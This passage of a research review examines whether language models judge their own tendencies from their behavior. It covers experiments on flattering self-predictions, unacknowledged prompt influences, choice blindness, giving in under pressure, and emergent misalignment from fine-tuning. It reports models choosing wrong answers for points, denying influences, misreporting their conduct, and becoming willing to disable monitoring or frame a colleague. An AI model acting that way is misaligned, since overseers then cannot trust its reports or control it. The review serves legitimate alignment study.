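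This is close to what Bem's postulate implies. When the models had a record of their behavior, any inside information they had about these tendencies added nothing the researchers could detect. The result doesn't show that models in ordinary use judge themselves by their behavior, because the researchers supplied the record and asked for a prediction from it. The record was also a list of measured rates, which is much tidier than the past behavior a model would find in a long conversation. Since it made no difference whose record it was, the models may have treated it as data about some AI system rather than as a record of their own behavior.

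### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself consistently made the answer more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly bad, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models were given the exact items. On academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

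Models' flattering predictions about themselves are sometimes at least as accurate as their predictions about AI agents in general. When models had only a description of the test that gave credit for wrong answers, they overestimated how often AI agents in general would misbehave by 31 points and underestimated their own rate by only 2. But the models that did misuse tools did so 42 points more often, on average, than they had predicted.

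More detail about a test could make the denials stronger. One Gemini model at first predicted that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. When the instructions explained that the researchers were counting how often it chose wrong answers for points, its prediction fell to zero. Similarly, a person may admit to sometimes "rounding up" expenses but deny ever cheating an employer.

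Blandfort and Pawar noticed that models often answered "would you" questions with a policy, such as "I would not", and a prediction of exactly zero. When asked about a typical assistant, the same model would estimate a frequency and explain how such systems tend to respond to pressure. The models may have been stating an intention when asked about themselves, as someone does when promising not to drink at a party, rather than reporting a belief about their behavior. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they will do, but a false prediction doesn't show that a model is mistaken about its own tendencies.

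### Why a model gave its answer

Researchers have studied models' accounts of their reasons for longer than their knowledge of their tendencies. In 2023, Turpin and co-authors put biases into prompts and asked models to explain their answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models generally rationalized their answers without mentioning the bias. Chen and co-authors followed this up in 2025 with models that write out their reasoning. These models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The pattern resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people, but such experiments mostly test whether a model mentions an influence without being asked about it, not whether it can report one when asked.

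Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models short factual questions together with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end each reply with a line naming any information they had relied on, or "none". To test whether a suggestion had mattered, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model hadn't originally given the suggested answer, or if it gave that answer in at least three of the repeats.

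Nine of eleven frontier models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two credited suggestions more freely, including many that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of non-influential ones, and GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%. To take both kinds of error into account, Zhou and colleagues used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

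For GPT-5 mini, this is ½ × (0.71 + 0.35) = 0.53, barely above the 0.50 a model would get by always answering "none". The highest score among the eleven models was 0.66, by GPT-5.5.

The researchers then trained smaller models to do this, using each model's own replies with only the last line rewritten. The new line attributed the answer to the suggestion if removing the suggestion would have changed the answer, and read "none" otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on new questions.

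| Version of the model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to credit only what changed its answer | 4% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Trained to mention influences in its reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Trained with the last lines shuffled | 22% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Trained with correct last lines | 86% | 14% | 0.86 |

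The shuffled version shows that the model didn't improve just by learning the format. But 0.86 overstates how much it learned about itself. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever it matches the answer scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on these tests, depending on the model and the questions, and anyone who can see the reply can apply it. Cases in which the answer and the suggestion agree are harder, because the model may have known the answer anyway. The matching rule does no better than chance on those, but Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77.

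Zhou and colleagues compare their task to the one Bem described in his 1972 chapter, since the model can't see the answers it would have given without the suggestion and has to infer what its answer depended on. It might use an internal cue, such as how uncertain it was, or a general theory about which questions are hard enough for a suggestion to matter. The researchers don't claim that the model introspects, because an outsider might be able to predict the influence from the question and the suggestion alone.

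A confabulation must be both false and sincere, so a model that leaves out an influence has not necessarily confabulated. If a user suggests Canberra and the model explains why Canberra is the capital of Australia without mentioning the suggestion, its account is incomplete but may contain nothing false. Answering "none" when asked what it relied on is worse, because that is a claim that could be false.

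A model that falsely writes "none" may still have been aware of the influence. The version of Qwen3-8B that learned to mention influences in its reasoning did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but it never credited an influential suggestion in its last line. Its reasoning often already contained the acknowledgment when it wrote "none", so it can't have lacked the information. Training had taught it to acknowledge influences in its reasoning but not in its last line. Zhou and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning models acknowledged misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

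Some of the false denials may not even be false. Suppose that a model would give the suggested answer 40% of the time without any suggestion. The chance that it gives that answer at most once in four tries is

0.6⁴ + 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.48

so if it goes along with the suggestion, the researchers will count the suggestion as influential almost half the time. A model that says "none" in such a case is not clearly wrong, since it might well have given the same answer on its own. Such cases are probably a minority, because human annotators questioned only 8 of 100 labels that they checked.

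The replies most likely to be confabulations are those that give a false source. Annotators examined 50 cases in which the trained Qwen3-8B had failed to credit a suggestion or other source, such as a note in the system prompt, that influenced its answer. In 32 of them, the model presented the answer as its own knowledge, although it had rarely given that answer without the added information. These replies are much like those of the people who praised a face they had not chosen. However, the model may not have been sincere, just as some people in such experiments were only playing along.

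## How models treat their own earlier choices and statements

When a researcher asks a language model about an earlier choice, the model may never have made one, unlike people in choice blindness experiments, who chose a face before an experimenter handed them the wrong one.

### Secret choices

Suppose a user tells a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The user asks a few questions, such as whether the number is even or above 5, and then asks for the number itself. If the model says 7, it seems natural to conclude that it picked 7 at the start and retained it.

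*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why this doesn't follow. The text so far determines a model's activations. Software can play the game many times, always taking the most likely token until the last question so that every run has the same transcript, and then draw only the final answer at random. If the model says 7 in one run and 3 in another, neither number can be a memory of a choice made at the start of that run, because the runs were identical until the final draw.

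To test this, Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and later asked which one they had secretly chosen. The table compares three kinds of transcript.

| What the transcript contained | What the models later reported |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly, and the reply "DONE" | Answers spread across the ten options |
| A statement that the secret choice was a particular option | That option, with about 99.9% of the probability |
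| A choice drawn at random from the model's own probabilities | That option, in about 99% of cases |

So the models could keep track of a secret choice very well if the transcript contained one. Otherwise they had not chosen anything and produced an option only when asked.

The models' reasons followed the same pattern. After a random draw settled the choice, they gave reasons that suited the option drawn. When the transcript supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it, they gave that reason. The invented reasons are more like those in the stockings experiment than those for the swapped faces, because the choice was real and only the explanation was made up.

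The result also changes how we should read an earlier finding by Luo and co-authors, who asked models to reveal their secret at several points in a guessing game. The answer kept changing, and they took this as a change in what the models believed. Shkolnikov got similar changes when no choice existed and almost none when the transcript stated a choice.

The argument rules out a choice that differs from run to run, but not a leaning that every run shares, since the activations after "DONE" may already favor 7 over 3 without settling on either. A model that writes out its reasoning could also note a number there, and that would be a real choice for as long as the software kept the note in the context window.

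In Bem's terms, a model in the first condition has no past behavior to go on and at most a weak internal cue. Once the transcript contains a choice, the model can read that choice, as any observer could.

### Words put in a model's mouth

When a model answers openly, its activations just before each word carry information about which words it is likely to produce. Lindsey tested whether Claude models use this information when asked if they meant to say something.

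He showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. When he asked whether the model had meant to say "bread" or had said it by accident, models typically answered that it was an accident.

This denial is weak evidence of introspection by itself. If the sentence has nothing to do with food, anyone who reads the transcript can see that "bread" is an odd reply, and the model may have relied on the same clue.

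Lindsey therefore repeated the exchange with the same text, but added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations at a point before the inserted word. The model then accepted the word as intentional more often. He measured this effect over 50 pairs of sentences and inserted words. It was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, although many of the other models showed it to some degree.

The experiment is good evidence of an internal cue because the model's verdict changed with its activations while the transcript stayed the same. An observer who had only the transcript would have to give the same verdict with and without the injection. When Lindsey instead injected "bread" only after the inserted word, while the user was asking whether it had been an accident, the model did not become more accepting in the same way. If the injection had merely made the model more likely to talk about bread,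 injecting it later should have worked too. He also compared the effect with that of injecting an unrelated word, and checked whether the model could still repeat the original sentence, to make sure that the injection hadn't overwritten what it had read.

He suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the reply with the word the earlier activations favored, and that a poor match leads the model to disown the word. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the layers. The best point for detecting injected thoughts was later, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

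The cue may not be a memory of an intention. With "bread" added to its activations, the model may process the earlier conversation as if it were related to bread. If it then works out from scratch what it would have said, "bread" will seem a reasonable answer. Lindsey accepts that the mechanism could lie anywhere between looking up a stored plan and recomputing the answer from the original text. The information is an internal cue in either case.

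The experiment also shows that a model doesn't automatically accept everything in its turn as its own. The word "bread" appeared in the assistant's turn every time, and the model usually disowned it unless a matching cue had been injected into its activations. The cue made the model more likely to accept the word but gave it no true reason for having written it, so the model made one up. In one example, it invented a link between the sentence and the word, then found its own explanation strange and backed away from it.

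### False reports of a preference

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiment to a common task in AI development. Developers show people two replies from a model, ask which is better, and use the answers in training. Wu had 50 people do this online for 20 pairs of replies each. For four of the pairs, the page where they explained their choice showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected.

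The participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had preferred an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The figure of 91% overstates how often people confabulated. Raters compared each explanation with both replies to see which one it described.

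| What the explanation matched | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said the reply was the wrong one | 9% |
| The reply the participant had chosen | 34.5% |
| The reply on the page | 21% |
| Neither in particular, as in "Good response" | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong reply. More than a third described the reply the person had originally chosen, so those people may have remembered their real reasons but missed the swap. Others may have written down their reasons without rereading the page. Language models classified the explanations, and Wu checked their classifications by hand.

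The participants' preferences were probably weak too. Their choices matched earlier raters' labels for the same kind of material only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

Wu then tested fifteen language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other developers. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. The user then misstated the model's choice, for example by saying "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had chosen B, and asked it to say more. In a control condition, the user made the same remark but correctly named the model's choice.

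Nine models accepted the false remark at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same response as focused and clear after being told that it had preferred A.

These models had a much easier task than the people did. The participants saw only one reply on the explanation page and had to remember which one they had picked, while the models still had their own choice and reasons in the context window and could catch the mistake by rereading them.

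To see what the models were relying on, Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons. Acceptance of the false remark rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one. The most striking rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the remark almost every time.

Wu concludes that some models detect a false remark by superficially matching it against their earlier text. This seems plausible for DeepSeek-R1, but the model could still read the letter. It may have missed the letter or treated the remark as a request to argue for the other reply. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a model has no record of its choice, and can't show whether any of the models used an internal cue.

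The models were also more likely to accept a false remark when their first preference was weak, as the weak-cue condition would predict. But Wu called a preference strong if it agreed with the original human label and weak if it didn't, without measuring how strongly the model held it. A model could therefore be very sure of a "weak" preference. For these weak preferences, the false remark also pointed to the reply that people liked better, so the model may have had good reason to switch once it looked again. The result may reflect the quality of the replies and have little to do with weak cues.

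Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the user correctly named the model's choice, said the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in across thirteen models was 91.4%. (Wu excluded the other two because of a coding error.) Models that rejected a false account of their choice readily changed it when pressed, so a change of mind under pressure is not evidence that a model has lost track of what it chose earlier.

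### Sticking to a visible answer

A model that can see its earlier answer may also treat having given that answer as a reason to believe it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this mainly on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked the model which of two numbers was a city's latitude, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. They then showed it an answer and an accuracy rate that supposedly came from another model, which didn't exist, and asked for a final answer. They sometimes left the model's first answer in the conversation and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

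This design would be impossible with people, because they can't forget an answer on request. Once the researchers had replaced the answer and run the text again, the model's context and activations contained no trace of the original choice. But the researchers had recorded the probability the model first gave each option, so they knew how confident it had been.

The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

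| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Real cities, advice against the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes given in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The model never changed its answer when that answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it added no new information about the city.

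The last row matters most for self-perception. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, seeing it no longer made Gemma less likely to switch. The answer was in the context in both cases, so its presence alone can't explain the effect.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a very easy question, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. As in Lindsey's experiment, the model didn't simply go along with whatever appeared in its own turn. The experiment with invented cities tested another possibility, that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. All the information in that experiment was in the prompt, and the effect was about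 as large as before.

One explanation is self-perception. The model may treat its earlier answer as evidence of what it believes, whereas another model's answer wouldn't be evidence of that. Kumaran and colleagues mention a similar theory of human confidence, in which people use their own choices as a stand-in for the evidence that led to them, but they favor a drive for self-consistency as the explanation. A model could also have learned from ordinary text that speakers tend to stand by what they have said, and continue that pattern without inferring anything about its beliefs. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

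The original confidence scores are a rough measure of how strong the model's internal evidence was. When the first answer was hidden and there was no advice, the model changed its answer most often where its confidence had been low. When the answer was visible, it never changed it, whatever its confidence. Seeing the answer therefore made the most difference where the internal evidence was weakest, as we would expect from Bem's condition. This is only modest support, because a confident model rarely changed its answer even when that answer was hidden, so there were few changes for the visible answer to prevent.

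The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose that it is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. By the rules of probability, its confidence in b should become

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, the model's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as this rule implies. In the example, that would take it from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch. Agreement from the adviser had almost the right effect. This fits Wu's finding that models resist false accounts of their choices but easily give the choices up.

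Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to an answer more when it was visible than when it was hidden. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and they may give different results on the test that changed who had given the answer.

### Essays about Putin

In the studies so far, the model's earlier behavior was a word or a choice. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tested whether writing a longer text would change a model's attitude. They adapted induced-compliance experiments done on people and had GPT-4o write essays about Russian president Vladimir Putin.

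In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 positive essays about Putin, 50 negative ones and 50 about a neutral topic, the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers then said they were moving on to an unrelated task and asked the model to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, including his overall leadership and his effect on Russia. They told it to rely on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. It still rated him 2.16 standard deviations higher after a positive essay than after a neutral one, and 1.80 standard deviations lower after a negative one.

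The second study, with 900 conversations, also varied whether the model was given a choice, which both Bem and the dissonance theorists considered important. In half of the conversations, the researchers told the model which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean, with each effect measured against the neutral essay in the same condition.

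| Essay | Ordered: rating | Ordered: effect | Nominal choice: rating | Nominal choice: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.846 | 2.01 | 1.241 | 2.75 |
| Neutral topic | −0.100 | | 0.005 | |
| Negative | −0.913 | 1.37 | −1.081 | 1.83 |

Measured against the neutral essay, nominal choice increased the shift in ratings by nearly the same amount for positive essays (0.29) and negative ones (0.27). Without that comparison, choice seems to matter more for the positive essay, because offering a choice also made the ratings slightly more positive after a neutral essay.

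The effects look very large by the standards of research on people, partly because researchers divide the difference in scores by how much the scores vary, and repeated answers from one model usually vary less than answers from many different people. But the shifts were also large in raw points. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one, and his effect on Russia two points higher. The researchers found the same pattern with essays about the leaders of China and Egypt.

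Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the quality and tone of 600 essays, and controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. This suggests that the effect is not mainly due to the model writing better essays when it had a choice and then finding them more convincing.

Discounting would predict the larger shift under nominal choice. But it also implies that the ordered essays should have had little effect, and they had a very large one. The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 2.32 when the model had a nominal choice and 1.76 when it was ordered to write. About three quarters of the shift therefore appeared even when the model had an obvious outside reason for writing what it did.

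Lehr and colleagues accept that much of this may be a "context window effect", in which positive text makes later text more positive. They argue that such an effect shouldn't depend on choice, and that the extra shift suggests an analog of a human sense of self.

Their argument relies on the belief that choice strongly affects people in the same way. In the replication at 39 laboratories, choice made no detectable difference to students' attitudes, so GPT-4o behaved more like people as psychology textbooks describe them than like those students. It may have learned from descriptions of the classic experiments that people who choose freely change their minds more. Its sensitivity to choice would then come from a general theory. Steven Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language as group biases are. But according to the same article, these experiments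 are standard material in introductory psychology courses, so a model's training data probably includes many accounts of them.

### The dispute over context

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that anything in a conversation that affects a language model, including an offer of choice, does so through the model's context, so context isn't a rival explanation. They add that small, arbitrary changes in the wording of a prompt can also have large effects on a model, and nobody takes those as signs of a self.

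Their second objection is that the explanation requires the model to distinguish between text it wrote and text someone gave it. They repeated the first Putin study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. The first repeat used the ordinary chat interface, the second used the API, and the third put the whole conversation in a single block of text that attributed the essay to either the model or the user. The ratings of Putin shifted toward the essay's view every time, even when the model had not written it.

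This is a serious problem for any account that attributes the basic shift to the model's view of its own behavior. A person who reads a persuasive essay may also come to agree with it, without having done anything from which to infer an opinion. However, Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their results do not explain why the shift grew when GPT-4o had nominally chosen the essay. That increase was the finding that mattered most to the original argument.

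Authorship clearly affects some models in some tasks. In the latitude experiments, a visible answer made the model less likely to change its answer only when the visible one seemed to be its own. Cummins and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that models don't meaningfully distinguish their own text from a user's, though GPT-4o may have ignored authorship when rating Putin.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human. They had claimed only that it mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they argue invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter. Even if those data show that authorship matters, the large effect of essays the model was ordered to write still needs an explanation that doesn't depend on choice.

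### Controls for self-inference

The first objection is correct that every answer from a model continues its context. This is compatible with self-inference, because a model that infers its opinion from its behavior also has to do so from the context. Researchers need to find out which features of the context affect the answer.

If positive text about Putin simply leads to more positive text, it shouldn't matter who wrote the essay or why. If the model treats the essay as evidence of its own opinion, the effect should shrink when someone else wrote the same essay or when the model was ordered to write it. A third control, changing the activations while keeping the text the same, tests whether an internal cue contributes to the effect. The table shows which of the experiments described above used each control.

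| Experiment | Author varied | Outside cause varied | Activations varied, text unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shkolnikov | No | No | No |
| Lindsey | No | No | Yes |
| Wu | No | No | No |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Lehr and colleagues, original studies | No | Yes | No |
| Cummins and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Varying choice alone isn't enough, because an offer of choice also changes the wording of the request. A better experiment would use the same essay in four conditions, with either the model or someone else as its author, and with either a free choice or an order behind it. Researchers could then calculate

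effect of self-inference = (own essay, free − own essay, ordered) − (other's essay, free − other's essay, ordered)

where each term is the model's rating of Putin after a positive essay. Suppose that choice raises the rating by 0.4 when the essay is the model's own. If it also raises the rating by 0.4 when the essay is someone else's, the result is zero, and the wording of the request is probably responsible. If it makes no difference for someone else's essay, the result is 0.4, and the model is taking into account both who wrote the essay and why.

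A positive result could still reflect a learned habit of consistency, since people in ordinary text also stand by what they chose to say more than by what they had to say. To separate this habit from self-inference, researchers could ask the model what another assistant thinks of Putin, given the same essay and the same reason for writing it. If the model infers its own view from what it wrote and why, it should give the same answer for both. A model that only tends to stay consistent with its own words could shift its rating of Putin without changing its judgment of the other assistant.

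## Whether fine-tuned models infer a character from their behavior

In the Putin experiments, GPT-4o's essay was still in the conversation when the researchers asked for its opinion, so the model could have treated the essay as evidence. A fine-tuned model has no such record of its training examples, so if it infers its character from them, it must do so during training.

### What a training step does

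Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to raise the model's score for each token of the desired reply. The pressure on that score is

pressure = 1 − p

where p is the probability that the model already gave the token. If the model gave the next piece of an insecure program a probability of 0.02, the pressure is 0.98. If it already gave it 0.90, the pressure is only 0.10.

The model never has to look back at what it has done and infer what sort of assistant would do it. The equivalent for Bem's walker would be an operation that gives her a stronger tendency to walk but no memory of any walks. If she then says she likes walking, the operation may have made her like it as well as strengthening the tendency.

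Reinforcement learning is closer to Bem's case, because the model writes the replies itself and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini before and after such training. The original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Models rewarded for insecure code or incorrect advice sometimes named another character instead, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. Models rewarded for incorrect advice did this on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

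The fine-tuned models name the character they are playing before they answer, so although they seem to be working out which character it is, they aren't inferring it from the answer. Training may have strengthened the character, which then showed up in the reasoning.

### Three readings of emergent misalignment

At least three hypotheses could explain why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful on other tasks and also calls itself harmful.

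On the self-inference reading, the model in effect treats the bad replies as its own conduct, infers that it has a bad character, and then acts and describes itself to match. On the shared-character reading, training strengthens a harmful character the model could already simulate, and that character produces both the conduct and the self-description. On the separate-learning reading, training changes the self-description through a separate process, so it can change independently of the conduct, though the two often change together.

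Researchers can't tell which of these readings is correct just by observing that models' behavior and self-descriptions change together. They can learn more by finding models whose self-descriptions don't match their behavior, or by changing either the behavior or the self-description and checking what happens to the other.

### Self-ratings that follow behavior

Vaugrante and colleagues mostly observed the two changing together. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and, separately, on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then tried to realign the models with secure code or correct answers. To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each and kept the worst. To measure harmful intentions, they asked the models what they would prefer to do in various situations.

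The table shows averages over the three sizes on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness and zero for harmful intentions.

| Measure | After harmful training | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia models: harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia models: harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Trivia models: self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code models: harmfulness of answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
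| Code models: harmful intentions | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code models: self-rated harmfulness | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The models also rated themselves on five similar scales, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. Across all six scales, the average rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19. Across 15 models, the correlation between harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79. That is high, but the models are far from independent because they are the same five versions at three sizes.

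The ratings of the trivia models recovered much further than their behavior did. The largest model did become much less harmful, falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The overall average therefore implies that the two smaller models fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56, although they no longer rated themselves as especially harmful. The smallest code model was slightly more harmful after realignment (0.23) than before it (0.21). (Vaugrante and colleagues tested each model only once after realignment, so we can't tell whether the ratings also recovered sooner.)

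The measure of harmfulness may exaggerate this gap. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 10% of the time, the worst of ten answers will be harmful about 65% of the time. A model that rated its typical answers could then accurately describe itself as mostly harmless.

Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that models keep track of how they now behave. If the models inferred their character, they may have judged themselves by their latest training examples, which were correct answers. But a learned self-description, which Vaugrante and colleagues accept as a possibility, would also change with the latest training. They take the close match between ratings and behavior as a sign that the models represent their own behavior consistently. The match is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the same training could have changed both.

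### When conduct and self-description disagree

Weckauff and colleagues found a much sharper split when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice never chose it. Yet these last three models gave harmful answers to 65%, 92% and 97% of the prompts, respectively, when the researchers kept the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but less clean split between the same two groups of data sets.

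In another test, each model saw one of its own answers, harmful or harmless, next to an invented answer of the opposite kind, and picked the one it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was harmful, but at or below chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was harmful.

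One model tended to pick the harmful answer as its own and the other the harmless answer, regardless of which they had written, so neither was recognizing its own work. Each seems to have applied a fixed description of itself, even when shown its own behavior.

The three models that called themselves aligned are a serious problem for self-inference as an explanation of why misalignment spreads. If a model becomes broadly harmful because it has concluded that it is bad, it should say so when asked. The models may have hidden such a conclusion, though nothing in the results suggests they did. They are also hard to explain on the shared-character reading, unless the character is one that does harm while presenting itself as good, as many fictional characters do.

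The explanation that fits best is that the models learn harmful behavior and self-assessment separately, and a preliminary look at their activations supports this. Weckauff and colleagues found one direction that tracked harmful behavior and another that tracked self-assessment. The two were nearly at right angles, but so are two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The finding shows that the two aren't the same signal, but a common cause could still affect both. The models that called themselves aligned did shift somewhat on the rating scales, from a baseline of 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41.

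### From self-description to conduct

If a model's view of itself guides its behavior, changing that view should change the behavior. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They made the model misaligned by training it on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They then asked the misaligned model questions from a data set about AI consciousness and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on its answers.

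The fresh copy became slightly more misaligned on average than the model that had written the answers. The increase came from two tests of willingness to act, in which a model could disable its monitoring or frame a human colleague. Answers the original GPT-4.1 had written about itself did not have this effect.

This is direct evidence that training on self-descriptions can change a model's behavior. Both self-inference and the shared-character reading predict this, since a model trained to talk like a bad character may go on to act like one. The result may also have little to do with the self. Tagade and colleagues note that subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait, might explain it. They could check by training a fresh copy on the misaligned model's answers about something other than itself, such as cooking.

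Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and then on bad financial, medical or sports advice. Compared with models trained only on the bad advice, these models rated themselves as more misaligned but gave harmful answers about as often. When the consciousness training came after the bad advice instead, both self-rated misalignment and harmful answers fell. Training the model to deny consciousness after the bad advice reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so the claim to be conscious can't have been the reason for the drop.

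Self-descriptions can also protect a model against misalignment. Tagade and colleagues mixed self-reports into the training on unpopular tastes, and this reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary harmless examples. The method worked less well for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. *Context Awareness*, a forum post, describes a related experiment. Researchers had a model assess itself before fine-tuning and added this assessment to each bad example, which gave moderate protection.

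### Training a model to recognize its own text

Tagade and colleagues also trained models to recognize their own writing. Each of 2,000 examples contained a news article and two summaries, one by the model and one by Claude, and the model learned to pick its own. This tests whether an ability related to self-knowledge affects behavior.

When the researchers applied self-recognition training to GPT-4.1 after it had become misaligned, its average misalignment fell from 0.49 to nearly the original model's 0.03. But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge worked about as well, and all four methods brought the score to between 0.05 and 0.08. On Qwen, self-recognition was the least effective of the four. So reversing misalignment doesn't seem to require training on anything related to the self.

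Self-recognition training did somewhat better as a preventive measure. When it came before the bad examples, it was the only method that lowered all four measures of misalignment in GPT-4.1, and the only one that never made misalignment substantially worse in any model. Training on correct financial and medical advice made Qwen more vulnerable to risky financial advice. The advantage of self-recognition training was its consistency, since another method sometimes gave a better result.

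Tagade and colleagues then tried to damage self-recognition by randomly choosing which answers to label correct. Qwen and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B became more misaligned than from the bad examples alone, whether training on the random labels came before or after training on those examples. OpenAI's safety checks rejected all of the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers could not measure them. They take these results as evidence that a disturbed identity contributes to misalignment. Random labels might do harm for other reasons, though, and assigning random answers on a task unrelated to authorship would be a good control.

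Training that made models misaligned also impaired their self-recognition, which fell to about chance in nearly every case. When the researchers asked "Who are you?" 100 times, most of these models gave many different kinds of answer and often failed to name their developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself normally, but it also became bad at recognizing its own summaries.

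Bem's theory could support two different predictions here. A model that can recognize its own text might treat its behavior as stronger evidence about itself, which should make bad examples more damaging. Or it might recognize that it did not write the bad examples and ignore them. The second possibility fits the results better, but Tagade and colleagues argue only that the training changes how models behave, not that it gives them real self-knowledge.

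### Training on first-person reactions

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Bem's own direction, from expressed reactions to beliefs about the self. The researchers took six beliefs from the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they trained ten open models on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses, not an experience.

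The models then chose among six replies in each of 96 new situations. Before training, they chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of questions left out of the training, including general statements about the self, explanations of events and ways of coping.

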